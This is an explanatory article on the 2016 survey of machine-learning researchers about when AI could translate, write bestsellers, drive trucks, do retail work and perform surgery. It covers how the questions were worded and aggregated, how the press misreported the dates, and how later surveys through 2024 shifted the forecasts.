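# Expert predictions of when AI will perform surgery, write bestsellers and take over retail selling, and how they have fared

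## What did the researchers predict, and what exactly were they asked?

In the spring of 2016 a small group of researchers asked specialists in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, when computers would be able to do tasks ranging from folding laundry to surgery. Six of the resulting dates have circulated ever since: AI would translate languages by 2024, write high-school essays by 2026, drive trucks by 2027, work in retail by 2031, write a bestselling book by 2049 and work as a surgeon by 2053. Two of those years have now come, but nobody can judge the forecasts from these short phrases alone, because they leave out most of what the specialists were asked.

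### Who asked, and who answered

Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a project that studies how AI is likely to develop, ran the survey with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans, according to the project's results page, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2016). The press credited it to Oxford, or to Oxford and Yale. Grace, Dafoe and Evans did list Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute as an affiliation in the paper that reported the results, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), and the institute helped fund the work. But respondents had little reason to think of it as an Oxford survey. The original questionnaire (AI Impacts, *2016 ESPAI questions printout*) ends with four names, listing Grace and Salvatier at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Dafoe at Yale and Zhang at MIT. It mentions Oxford only in offering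 an invitation to a separate survey on automation and jobs.

The group wrote to researchers who had published papers in 2015 at NIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems) or ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning), two of the field's leading conferences. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 (21%) responded between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The group expected the questions to take about 12 minutes and sent $250 to every tenth person who finished. The invitation did not mention the subject, because people with strong views about the future of AI might otherwise have been the most likely to reply.

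Only one in five researchers responded, so those who did may not have been representative. Grace and colleagues compared them with a random sample of non-respondents and judged the differences small. But non-respondents had about 4,500 citations on average against 2,700 for respondents, and 11.1 years in the field against 8.6, so the survey leaned towards junior people. This probably had little effect on the results, because neither seniority nor citation count predicted what respondents thought about the arrival of human-level AI.

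Another limit on their expertise matters more for the predictions about surgery, books and shops. The respondents knew machine learning, and 82% of them worked in universities. The organisers had not picked anyone for knowing what surgeons do or how books become bestsellers, so on those subjects the respondents were guessing much as other educated people would.

### Six dates from two kinds of question

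Each date is a 50% year, the year by which a forecast gives an event an even chance of happening. Grace and colleagues chose six of these dates for their paper's abstract, and kept the same six when the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published it in *Viewpoint* as Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2018). The table shows each date with a slightly shortened version of the question that produced it.

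| Phrase in the abstract | 50% year | Kind of question | What respondents had in front of them | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 2024 | Task | Match an amateur who speaks both languages fluently but is "unskilled at translation", on most kinds of text and in most widely spoken languages, Czech, Chinese and Arabic included | 42 |
| Writing high-school essays | 2026 | Task | Produce a history essay "that would receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors" | 42 |
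| Driving a truck | 2027 | Occupation | The job title "Truck driver" | Not given |
| Working in retail | 2031 | Occupation | The job title "Retail salesperson" | Not given |
| Writing a bestselling book | 2049 | Task | Write a short story or novel "good enough to make it to the New York Times best-seller list" | 27 |
| Working as a surgeon | 2053 | Occupation | The job title "Surgeon" | Not given |

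The survey had 352 participants, but none of these forecasts comes from all of them. Each participant received a random subset of the questions, and those who reached the tasks saw four of the 32. As a result, 27 people estimated when AI would write a bestseller, fewer than one in twelve of those who took part. Grace and colleagues do not report separate counts for the three occupations.

Translation, essays and the bestseller were tasks, each with a sentence or two of description and a standard to reach. The standards were lower than the abstract suggests. In it, Grace and colleagues introduce their dates as the times when AI will "outperform humans", but the translation question required only the level of a bilingual amateur. The essay question required good marks and a clean result from plagiarism software, with no comparison to a human writer. In the caption to their timeline, they describe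 every milestone as human expert or professional performance, which is wrong for translation. The bestseller standard is higher, but it too concerns the quality of the text. The machine had to write something good enough for the bestseller list, but it didn't need a publisher, a marketing budget or an actual place on the list.

Truck driver, retail salesperson and surgeon were listed as occupations, alongside "AI researcher". Respondents saw only the job titles and a general definition of what it would mean to automate a job, so each had to decide what the job includes. A surgeon's work could mean just the operation, or also deciding whether to operate, talking with the patient and providing care afterwards. Two respondents could therefore give quite different dates even if they agreed about AI. "Retail salesperson" is also narrower than "working in retail", the phrase in the abstract, which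 would include people who stock the shelves.

Under the general definition, a job counted as automatable once unaided machines could do it "better and more cheaply than human workers". A task had only to meet the standard in its own description, with no condition on price. In *Some survey results!*, a blog post that followed the paper, Grace (2017) warned readers that the survey mixed the two, and that a narrow task should come much earlier than a job with a similar name because the job includes the task and much else. For example, someone who compared the task labelled "math research" with the occupation "AI researcher" might conclude that AI research is harder, when "really the '-er' is all-important".

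The same warning applies to the two latest dates in the table, for the bestseller and the surgeon. The first is for a machine producing a single piece of writing of a certain quality, at any cost, while the second is for machines being both better and cheaper than people across a whole profession. So although the dates are only four years apart, they don't show whether the respondents thought novels and operations were about equally hard for a machine.

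### Possible is not the same as in use

The predictions depend mainly on two definitions. In its heading to the task questions, AI Impacts calls a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it in less than a year, if it chose to. Respondents were to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to. For the occupations, a job is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The organisers also told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to leave aside anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a jury member.

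So both definitions concern what machines could do, not how they are used. If a machine in 2031 can serve customers in a shoe shop better than the staff and at lower cost, the forecast has come true on the survey's terms, even if the chain keeps its staff because shoppers like them. If the chain instead replaces everyone with a kiosk that is cheaper but worse, the forecast has still not come true. Employment figures and the equipment in shops are evidence about such a forecast, but they aren't conclusive. In surgery, the gap between capability and use could be even wider, since regulators, insurers and patients might all hold back a machine that already met the definition.

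A task can count as feasible even if AI has never done it. If a leading laboratory could produce a novel of bestseller quality with a year's work but never does, the forecast is still correct. Anyone who scores these predictions therefore has to judge what a laboratory could have done, and reasonable people will sometimes disagree.

The organisers used the same language for two much larger milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that machines can do every task without help, to a higher standard and at a lower cost than people. Full automation of labor (FAOL) means that every occupation is fully automatable. Most respondents answered a question about HLMI. A smaller group considered the four named occupations, suggested a job they expected to be among the last automated, and then forecast FAOL. Grace and colleagues report an even chance of HLMI within 45 years of the survey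 (by 2061) and of FAOL within 122 years (by 2138). A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so it is illogical to put FAOL 77 years after HLMI, and the gap is an early sign of how much the answers depended on the wording.

### What an even chance commits a forecaster to

The survey's date of 2053 for surgeons is the year by which the forecast gives machines a 50% chance of meeting the definition. If the respondents were good forecasters, roughly half of all the things they predicted should arrive after their 50% years, some of them long after. A single date is therefore hard to prove wrong. The forecast would not be refuted if a machine surgeon arrived in 2035, or if there were still none in 2060. Only a batch of dates can be proved wrong, if far more than half of the predicted events come early or far more than half come late.

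The answers behind the dates were wide, as they should have been. Some respondents had to say in how many years a job would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being fully automatable. For surgeons, AI Impacts reports median answers of 10, 30 and 50 years. In calendar terms, the middle respondent saw one chance in ten that surgery would be fully automatable by 2026, an even chance by 2046, and one chance in ten that it would still not be by 2066. The medians for the bestselling book were the same three numbers. Retail sales had 5, 13.5 and 20 years, and the school essay 2, 7 and 15. (The middle figures fall a little short of the headline dates, which average in a second group of respondents who answered the question in another form and leaned later.)

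The respondents also disagreed widely, which a single 50% year doesn't show. Those with a first degree from Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with one from North America. Few seem to have noticed this disagreement, as more than half said they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would come.

### From probabilities to flat dates

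Altmetric, a firm that tracks online attention to research, ranked the paper the sixteenth most discussed in the world in 2017, according to *Media*, a list of coverage on Grace's own site. According to AI Impacts' *Media discussion of 2016 ESPAI*, more than 20 newspapers, broadcasters and blogs covered the paper, and most of them summarized its findings. The summaries tended to omit that the researchers had given an even chance of AI reaching each milestone by the predicted date.

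In *This is when robots will start beating humans at every task*, a Business Insider article that the World Economic Forum republished, Weller and Gould (2017) told readers not to expect humans to be driving large trucks by 2027 or performing delicate operations by 2053. They wrote that AI was "slated to take over" in those years. They later used "could" and "may", but didn't explain that each date marked only a 50% chance. They also gave 2051 as the year for all human tasks, although the forecast of 45 years from 2016 gives 2061.

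Other outlets confused what AI would be able to do with what it would be used for. Digital Journal's *By 2060 experts predict AI will beat us at everything* turned the surgery forecast into a claim that robots will perform most operations by 2053, but the researchers had not been asked about that. InsideHook's *Machines Will Take Your Job in _____ Years* (2017) advertised a study that "knows the exact moment AI will make you superfluous", and advised translators to worry about their jobs. The translation question was about matching someone unskilled at translation, and translator was not among the occupations in the survey.

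Some journalists were more careful. Lubin, in *Experts Predict When A.I. Will Beat Humans In Everything*, used the word "likely" for each forecast and mentioned the wide range of opinion, though even "likely" is too strong for a 50% chance. According to AI Impacts, ZDNet was one of the few to notice a condition in the question about the board game Go. The question allowed the machine only as many practice games as a top human player has had, perhaps 50,000, while the program AlphaGo had played roughly a hundred million. That is why the respondents put the Go milestone more than 17 years away, even though AlphaGo had already beaten a champion by the time of the survey.

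The press is only partly to blame for reporting the dates without probabilities. In their abstract, Grace and colleagues give the six dates in a single sentence that begins "Researchers predict AI will outperform humans" and uses phrases such as "by 2049" and "by 2053" with no probability attached. The next sentence mentions a "50% chance", but applies it to all tasks and all jobs. A reporter could therefore have copied the sentence with the six dates accurately and still left out the probability.

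## How were individual guesses turned into one date, and how much did the wording matter?

Each respondent to the 2016 survey gave three numbers for when a machine could work as a surgeon, and the organisers combined everyone's numbers into a single date, 2053. How they combined the answers moved some dates by a few years, and the wording of the questions moved others by decades.

### From three answers to one curve

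The organisers asked half the respondents in how many years an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened (fixed-probabilities questions). They asked the other half how likely the event was within 10, 20 and 50 years (fixed-years questions). Either way, each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability.

To fill in the years between, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's three pairs, showing the probability that the event has happened by any given year. They used the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and rise towards 100%, with one setting for the shape of the rise and another for how long it takes. They chose the settings by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the three stated probabilities. Two settings are enough to match two points exactly but usually not three, so many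 of the curves miss at least one of the respondent's answers.

Then they averaged the curves. If F₁(t) is the probability that the first respondent's curve gives for t years after the survey, F₂(t) the second's, and so on, the aggregate forecast for n respondents is

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

and the 50% year is the year in which F(t) reaches 0.5. Confusingly, the paper labels these dates "median" estimates. AI Impacts takes the word to mean the halfway point of the averaged curve, not the middle respondent's answer, and the two can differ.

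### Three people, three possible dates

Suppose that only three people forecast some event, and that they expect an even chance of it within 10, 30 and 100 years. Suppose also that each has an exponential curve, the simplest kind of gamma curve. For someone who expects an even chance within m years, it is

F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

At 27.7 years, the first person's curve is at 85%, the second's at 47% and the third's at 17%. These average 50%, so the aggregate forecast is 27.7 years. The median of the three dates is 30 years and their mean is 46.7 years, and both are also fair summaries of the same opinions.

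The averaged curve is much less sensitive to extreme answers than the mean of the dates. If the third person says 1,000 years instead of 100, the mean jumps to about 347 years, but the averaged curve still crosses 50% after about 36 years. Even if the third person says "never", it crosses after about 37. This helps because some people do say "never". In the 2023 rerun of the survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*) entered those answers as 100 million years and found that the exact figure made no difference to their results.

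Averaging also widens the forecast at both ends. The second person's curve reaches 10% at about 5 years and 90% at about 100 years. The average of all three reaches 10% at about 3 years and 90% at about 181 years, because the most optimistic person's curve raises the early part of the average and the most pessimistic person's curve lowers the late part.

The bestseller also has two dates, for a related reason. The aggregate forecast gives 2049, but the writer Scott Alexander gives 2046 in a table of median answers in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay on how the survey fared. His date matches the median answer of 30 years from people with fixed-probabilities questions. The aggregate also includes people with fixed-years questions, whose median answers were a 1% chance within 10 years, 25% within 20 and 62.5% within 50. A straight line between the last two reaches 50% after about 40 years,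 in 2056. These later answers outweighed any effect like the one in the three-person example, where averaging brought the date forward from 30 years to 27.7. The school essay's date is also later in the paper's abstract (2026) than in Alexander's table (2023).

The effect of averaging alone is easier to see in the early years of the forecast for full automation of labor (FAOL), the milestone for all jobs. The median answer was a 10% chance within 50 years among people asked the fixed-probabilities questions, and a 0.01% chance within 20 years among those asked the fixed-years questions. But the aggregate forecast reaches 10% after only 20 years. Most of that 10% must come from a minority who thought FAOL might be close.

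### Asking for a year or for a probability

The two kinds of question should produce the same curve, but the medians that AI Impacts published for them are often far apart. Someone who answers "10 years" when asked how long it will take for the chance to reach 50% should also answer "50%" when asked for the chance within 10 years. Different people answered the two versions, but they came from the same sample, so their typical answers should have been similar.

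| Milestone | Median answer when respondents had to give the years | Median answer when respondents had to give the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Song good enough for the US Top 40 | 50% chance in 10 years | 27.5% chance within 10 years |
| Retail salesperson | 90% chance in 20 years | 60% chance within 20 years |
| Bestselling book | 90% chance in 50 years | 62.5% chance within 50 years |
| Surgeon | 90% chance in 50 years | 50% chance within 50 years |
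| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | 50% chance in 40 years | 30% chance within 40 years |

For surgeons, this means that one group thought machines would almost certainly meet the definition by 2066, while the other thought it as likely as not. (The odd span of 40 years for HLMI, the milestone for all tasks, comes from a typing error. The organisers meant to ask about 50 years, and they kept the mistake in later surveys so that the results would stay comparable.)

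Only 38 people answered the question about the song, so luck could explain a gap between the two wordings on any one task. But fixed-years questions produced later dates for most tasks and occupations, as they had in the organisers' trials with other people. One exception was transcribing speech in a noisy room, where the fixed-years group was more optimistic. Its median answer was a 65% chance within 10 years, while the other group's median was 10 years for a 50% chance.

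The larger 2023 sample leaves little doubt that the wording affects the answers. That year, respondents given fixed-years questions put HLMI 34 years away, while those given fixed-probabilities questions put it 17 years away. Tom Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found a similar split over retail salespeople. Among people given the fixed-years question, the median view was an even chance by 2043, but about 85% of those asked to name a year for an even chance named 2043 or earlier.

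Misunderstanding may explain some of this. In 2023, 206 participants gave probabilities that fell for later years, which is impossible, and some seem to have divided 100% among the three periods. Grace and colleagues removed the answers they could identify as mistakes. But someone who made the same mistake and wrote 10%, 30% and 60% could have passed the checks and looked like a forecaster who really expected rather late dates.

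The organisers saw the problem in 2016 and decided to pool the two groups. Grace and colleagues argue that the wordings are logically equivalent and correspond to different points on the same curve. Earlier research on forecasting had found similar differences but had not clearly shown which wording leads to better predictions, so they "simply average" over both. This is sensible because it avoids relying entirely on what might be the worse question, but averaging only cancels errors that lie on opposite sides of the truth. If both wordings produce dates that are too late, the average is too late as well. In their paper on the later surveys, Grace and colleagues count such effects as evidence against the forecasts' accuracy. They reason that if a seemingly unimportant change in a question changes the answers a lot, even the average answer is a poor guide.

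### Tasks or jobs

Asking about jobs (FAOL) instead of tasks (HLMI) made an even bigger difference, moving the forecast from 45 years away to 122. The raw answers also show a large gap, so the averaging method didn't create it. With fixed-probabilities questions, the median answer for an even chance was 40 years for HLMI and 90 for FAOL. With fixed-years questions, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL. Respondents even expected HLMI sooner than the automation of a single occupation, AI researcher, which had a median of 50 years.

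The gap has stayed above 60 years in every round of the survey, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes it. Respondents may see tasks and jobs as less closely connected than the organisers do. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which might also explain part of the gap. But it could explain a 77-year difference only if respondents thought such a disruption very likely.

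The order of the questions seems a better explanation. Before they forecast FAOL, respondents had to estimate when four occupations would be automated and then think of a job that would be among the last. In 2016 the median answer for an even chance of automating that last job was 100 years, close to the 90 years for FAOL. Respondents seem to have had a very hard job in mind and given much the same date for automating all jobs. Those who forecast HLMI had no such prompt, and may have pictured something vaguer and easier.

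Some respondents may also have been predicting when employers would actually replace workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". This is a mistake, because the definition excluded adoption. But if professional analysts can read the phrase that way, some respondents probably did too, which would have made their dates later.

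Alexander thinks the wording mattered because most respondents had no settled view. A researcher who builds vision software, for example, may never have considered when machines will do every job. Alexander argues that people without a firm opinion make one up when asked, and small cues then matter a lot. He compares the respondents to the public in a 2010 poll, in which more people supported military service by "gays" than by "homosexuals".

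The 2016 answers fit this account. A third of respondents said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about when something like HLMI would arrive. For 15 of the 32 tasks, the median estimate of when AI would have an even chance of success was exactly 10 years away. These included building any Lego set, imitating Taylor Swift, beating the fastest runners over 5 kilometres and working out the physical laws of a virtual world. Such different problems are unlikely to be equally far from a solution, so respondents may often have chosen ten years as a round number for tasks they considered hard, but not very hard.

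### Who was guessing

The dates for particular jobs also depended on where respondents took their first degree. Grace and colleagues give separate aggregate forecasts for three regions, in years from 2016 until there is an even chance that AI can do the job.

| Occupation | Asia | North America | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 10.6 | 13.2 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 20.2 | 18.8 |
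| Surgeon | 31.4 | 41.0 | 46.4 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 123.6 | 80.0 |

If the survey had reached only people educated in Asia, the date for retail would have been 2026 instead of 2031, and the date for surgeons 2047 instead of 2053. With only Europeans, the date for surgeons would have been 2062. These regional figures are rough, because only 97 people answered the question about FAOL, which was in the same block as the occupations. If they divided by region as the whole sample did, each regional figure rests on about 25 to 30 people. The order of the regions also varies by occupation, with Europeans giving the latest date for surgeons but by far the earliest for AI researchers.

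The regional difference is better established for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which more people forecast. People with North American degrees gave dates nearly three times as far in the future as people with Asian degrees, after adjustment for gender, citations, seniority and question wording. Grace and colleagues do not explain this difference. In the same analysis, people asked to give years for fixed probabilities gave dates about 29% nearer than the rest, though this effect was only just statistically significant.

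Region predicted the answers so well that a much higher response rate from one part of the world could have skewed the results, but this doesn't seem to have happened. People educated in Asia made up 30.5% of respondents and 34.3% of a sample of non-respondents. For people educated in North America, the figures were 25.4% and 22.1%. These differences could easily be due to chance, but if they are real, they made the published dates slightly too late.

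Enthusiasts for the subject do not seem to have dominated the replies. Only 8% of respondents in 2016 had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, and the figure in 2023 was about the same. The 2023 survey under-represented some groups. According to Grace and colleagues, people working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person on the list. Most such traits were not clearly related to forecasts of HLMI.

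These checks cover only what the organisers could look up, so people with different opinions but similar careers may have stayed away. The checks also don't show what specialists outside machine learning would have said. Grace and colleagues compare their results with a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who asked AI and robotics experts almost the same question about HLMI. His median dates were 2061 for the AI experts and 2065 for the roboticists, against 2057 for the machine-learning researchers when the question took the same form. The similar dates are reassuring about HLMI, but Walsh's survey doesn't show whether roboticists would have agreed with the machine-learning researchers about surgeons, where their knowledge would have been more relevant.

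### Would a different analysis give different dates?

Adamczewski reanalyzed the raw answers from 2023, making four changes to the method. AI Impacts published his analysis and plans to use his code for future surveys, so his criticisms come from someone close to the project. He rated how much each change matters and how sure he is that it is an improvement.

| Earlier practice | Adamczewski's change | Effect | His confidence that it is better |
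|---|---|---|---|
| Show a few randomly chosen individual curves | Show the range that holds the middle half of respondents | High, on how readers understand the result | Very high |
| Report HLMI and FAOL separately | Combine them, with equal weight | High, on how readers understand the result | Moderate |
| Average the curves | Take the median of the curves | High, on the numbers | Very low |
| Fit gamma curves | Fit flexible curves that pass through all three points | Minimal, on the numbers | High |

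The gamma curves are a small problem, though some fit badly. He informally estimates that in more than 15% of cases, the curve was extremely far from at least one of the respondent's answers. One person gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve made it 99.98%. This can happen because least squares penalizes a gap of a few percentage points equally near certainty and near 50%, although near certainty the gap means a much larger change in the odds. But most of the fits were acceptable, and replacing all the gamma curves with his flexible ones hardly moved the aggregate. The flexible curves are his proprietary design, but that matters less because the results depend little on them.

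Taking the median changes the numbers more. In the three-person example, the median curve is the second person's, which is below the average in the early years and above it in the late ones. Adamczewski found this pattern for surgeons, retail salespeople and every other occupation he checked. He isn't confident that the median is better, and chose it mainly for convenience, because it gives the same result whether he takes the middle probability for each year or the middle year for each probability. He couldn't use the mean of the years. For FAOL, the mean time to a 50% chance was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70, presumably because a few people had said "never".

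With three of the four changes, he gets a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The fourth, which concerns the range of opinion, doesn't affect the central curve. The earlier method gave 2031, 2047 and 2110 for HLMI. Most of the shift from 2047 to 2073 comes from combining the HLMI answers with those about FAOL, since the two methods give very similar 50% years when applied to each question separately.

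Whether to combine the HLMI and FAOL answers is open to argument. If the questions describe the same event, keeping the answers separate lets readers pick the date they like, and Adamczewski found that they do. Of seven later papers that cited either result, six gave only the HLMI date and none gave only the FAOL date. He also points out that the organisers already pool fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, so they can't object to pooling different wordings in general. But a combined date of 2073 is a compromise between two groups who may have been imagining different things, and it hides the disagreement that most needs explaining.

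The change Adamczewski is surest of is showing the spread of opinion. On their 2016 timeline, Grace and colleagues drew a bar for each milestone from the year when the aggregate forecast reaches 25% to the year when it reaches 75%, without printing the numbers. The bars show how uncertain the pooled forecast is, but not how much individuals disagreed. The paper's graph of HLMI also has a narrow shaded band, which readers could easily mistake for agreement. It shows only how much the average might have changed with a different sample of researchers. In the 2023 data, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. On FAOL by 2080 or 2100, Adamczewski found one large group near 0% and another near 100%, so hardly anyone's answer was close to an average in the middle. He recommends always giving at least two points on the curve, never just the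 year when the forecast reaches 50%.

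## How have researchers' own dates moved since 2016?

Researchers have answered much the same questions in four more surveys since 2016. By 2023 they expected AI to be able to write a bestseller at least 16 years sooner than the 2016 respondents had. By the end of 2024 they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which machines can do every task, 19 years sooner than in 2016. But they expected surgeons and retail salespeople to be automated later than the 2016 respondents had. Researchers may have changed their dates because they learned something between surveys, or they may just pick a date that feels comfortably far off whenever they are asked.

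### The later surveys

In the autumn of 2019, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who had helped run the 2016 survey, worked with new colleagues to survey researchers who had published at the same two conferences. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) analysed forecasts from 296 people. The new survey asked about 18 of the 2016 tasks, including writing a bestseller, but not about surgeons or retail salespeople. The team also contacted all 352 people who had responded in 2016, and could compare the old and new forecasts of 49 of them.

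AI Impacts ran the other three surveys and kept most of the 2016 wording. In the summer of 2022, a few months before the launch of ChatGPT, 738 people took part. In October 2023, 2,778 did, because the organisers invited authors from six conferences and journals instead of two. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 15% of those it reached responded, and it offered each of them $50. Each task received around 250 estimates, compared with 27 for the bestseller in 2016, so chance affects the 2023 figures much less. Grace and colleagues published both sets of results in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025.

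The organisers ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. They sent 19,874 invitations and analysed 1,580 responses, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. The organisers think the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. The article gives new dates for HLMI and for full automation of labor (FAOL), when machines can do every job, but none for particular tasks or jobs. Another press account, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, gives no dates for AI milestones. The most recent dates available for surgeons, bestsellers and retail are therefore from 2023.

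The table shows the 50% years from each survey. A dash means the survey did not ask the question or no date is available.

| Forecast | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 2053 | – | After 2053 | After 2053, but earlier than in 2022 | – |
| Retail salesperson | 2031 | – | After 2031 | After 2031, but earlier than in 2022 | – |
| Bestselling book | 2049 | 2034 | Later than in 2023 | 2033 or earlier | – |
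| HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| FAOL | 2138 | – | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |

Some entries are only limits because Grace and colleagues show the 2022 and 2023 dates for tasks and jobs on graphs, without printing the years. They report that the dates for surgeons and retail salespeople were later in both years than in 2016, but earlier in 2023 than in 2022, and that researchers in 2023 gave all but six of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. Writing a bestseller was not among the six, which included wiring a house and solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics.

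The 2019 date for HLMI isn't strictly comparable with the others. Zhang and colleagues gave their new respondents an easier definition, under which machines need only beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. These respondents still gave almost the same date as those surveyed in 2016.

### Why the bestseller has two dates for 2016

Zhang and colleagues report that the predicted date for AI writing a bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, although the well-known 2016 date is 2049. The 2059 and 2049 dates come from the same 27 people's answers, analysed in different ways. The original paper fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Zhang and colleagues fitted the same kind of curves, but then drew a single curve from their median shape setting and median scale setting. They preferred this method because earlier research had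 found it more accurate and less sensitive to extreme answers.

The new method moves the 2016 date for HLMI only slightly, from 2061 to 2058, but it moves the 2016 date for a bestseller ten years later, from 2049 to 2059. With the same method applied to both years, the bestseller date therefore became 25 years earlier between 2016 and 2019, going from 2059 to 2034. Comparing 2049 with 2034 mixes two methods and makes the change look like 15 years.

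Even so, a 25-year move in three years is huge, especially as the question had become harder. In 2016 the machine had to write a story or novel good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list. In 2019 it had to write a novel that reached the list, and respondents had to say when someone would achieve this and make it public, rather than when a laboratory could do it. The raw answers also moved a long way. Among people asked to name years, the median time until an even chance fell from 30 years to 15. Among those asked for probabilities, the median chance within ten years rose from 1% to 20%.

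Zhang and colleagues suggest that progress in language models may be the reason. But only 35 people answered the question in 2019, and the change for this task was not statistically significant. The 2023 survey is better evidence, because far more people answered and the date was still no later than 2033. The bestseller's date also moved more than any other task's between 2022 and 2023. Leaving out the most extreme answers, Grace and colleagues found that the average wait people expected before AI had an even chance of writing a bestseller had fallen by 6.1 years.

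### Every task sooner, but surgeons later

Between 2016 and 2023, the predicted date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 14 years earlier. But the dates for surgeons, retail salespeople and truck drivers moved later, as did those for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared. In 2016, respondents expected machines to master surgery eight years before HLMI. By 2023, the date for surgery was later than the date for HLMI, even though HLMI includes everything a surgeon does.

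The figure of 15 out of 18 overstates how widely the dates slipped. The later surveys repeated all 32 tasks from 2016, and Grace and colleagues use all of them to compare 2023 with 2022. It is unclear why the comparison with 2016 covers only 18. If the dates for the other 14 had all moved earlier, the full count would be 17 earlier and 15 later.

Some dates also had to move later because of how the organisers calculate them. Each respondent's curve starts at zero on the day of the survey, so the 50% year can never lie in the past. In 2022 and 2023 the organisers asked again about every task from 2016, even those they thought AI might already have managed. Any task that the 2016 respondents had expected before 2022 therefore had to get a later date. This included beating the best poker players, which Zhang and colleagues calculate the 2016 respondents had expected by the middle of 2021, and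 which a program called Pluribus did in July 2019.

This can't explain the later dates for surgeons and retail salespeople, which were still well in the future. Those dates are easier to understand if we separate the six years before the 2022 survey from the one year after it.

From 2016 to 2022 the predicted date for HLMI barely moved, but the date for FAOL moved 26 years later and the dates for most of the 18 tasks also moved later. From 2022 to 2023 most dates moved earlier, HLMI by 13 years and FAOL by 48. The dates for all four named occupations also moved earlier, as did those for 21 of the 32 tasks, while the other 11 moved later. On average the task dates moved only one year earlier, which was not enough to reverse the delays from 2016 to 2022. They had less room to move, since a task already expected within ten years can't move 13 years earlier.

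The change in 2023 does not seem to be due to who answered. Grace and colleagues found that authors from the four added conferences and journals held much the same opinions as those from the original two. The mix of question types doesn't explain it either. Even the people asked for probabilities, who tend to give later dates, put HLMI 34 years away in 2023, compared with 37 years for all respondents in 2022.

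It is less clear why the HLMI date held steady before 2022 while the dates for particular jobs slipped. The wording of the questions may be part of the reason. People asked about automating surgery probably think of hands, instruments and patients, and may remember how slowly robots have improved. "Every task" is less concrete, so their answers may depend more on a general feeling about how fast AI is moving. If so, exciting news should move the HLMI date more than the date for a physical job such as surgery. That happened after ChatGPT: among people asked to name years, the average wait fell by about 12 years for HLMI, roughly twice as much as for surgery. But the wait for automating AI researchers fell by almost 22 years, so the date for a single job can move even more than the date for every task.

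The year by which respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving has moved later since 2016. It was 2025 in the 2016 survey, 2029 in the 2022 survey and 2027 in the 2023 survey. Compared with the 2016 respondents, those in 2023 were more confident that HLMI would arrive by mid-century but thought it less likely to arrive by 2025.

### Do experts name a date or a distance?

According to Platt's law, a half-serious rule named after the writer Charles Platt, forecasts always put human-level AI about 30 years away. More generally, experts might feel that something is "ten years off" or "thirty years off" and repeat that number each time they are asked. If so, the predicted date would move one year later each year, and the forecast would contain no information about when the event will happen.

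Forecasts for HLMI do not fit Platt's law. Respondents put it 45 years away in 2016, 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 at the end of 2024. If the distance had stayed at 45 years, the latest date would be about 2069, not 2042. The older record seems to fit the law better. Zhang and colleagues knew of 19 surveys about human-level AI, going back to 1972. Most of the dates in them fell between 2035 and 2050, but surveys since 2016 mostly gave dates between 2040 and 2070.

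The dates for tasks fit the rule better than the dates for HLMI do. Scott Alexander compared the task dates from 2016 and 2022 and calculated that the typical one had slipped by three years. The slip would have been six years if respondents had always placed a task the same number of years away, and zero if they had kept to their original dates. Three years is halfway, so a task predicted in 2016 to be ten years away was typically about seven years away in the 2022 predictions.

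The 2019 answers allow a second, rougher test. Zhang and colleagues report the median answers of respondents who were asked to name years, for the 18 tasks that appeared in both 2016 and 2019. The typical wait for a 50% chance of AI doing a task was 10 years in 2016 and 8.5 years in 2019. The surveys were about 3.4 years apart, so the wait would have fallen to 6.6 years if the predicted dates had not changed. It fell by only 1.5 years, a little under half of the time that had passed, which is close to what Alexander found. The harder standard in 2019 probably accounts for part of the shift to later dates. One task was also more difficult, because a ten-page college essay had replaced the high-school essay.

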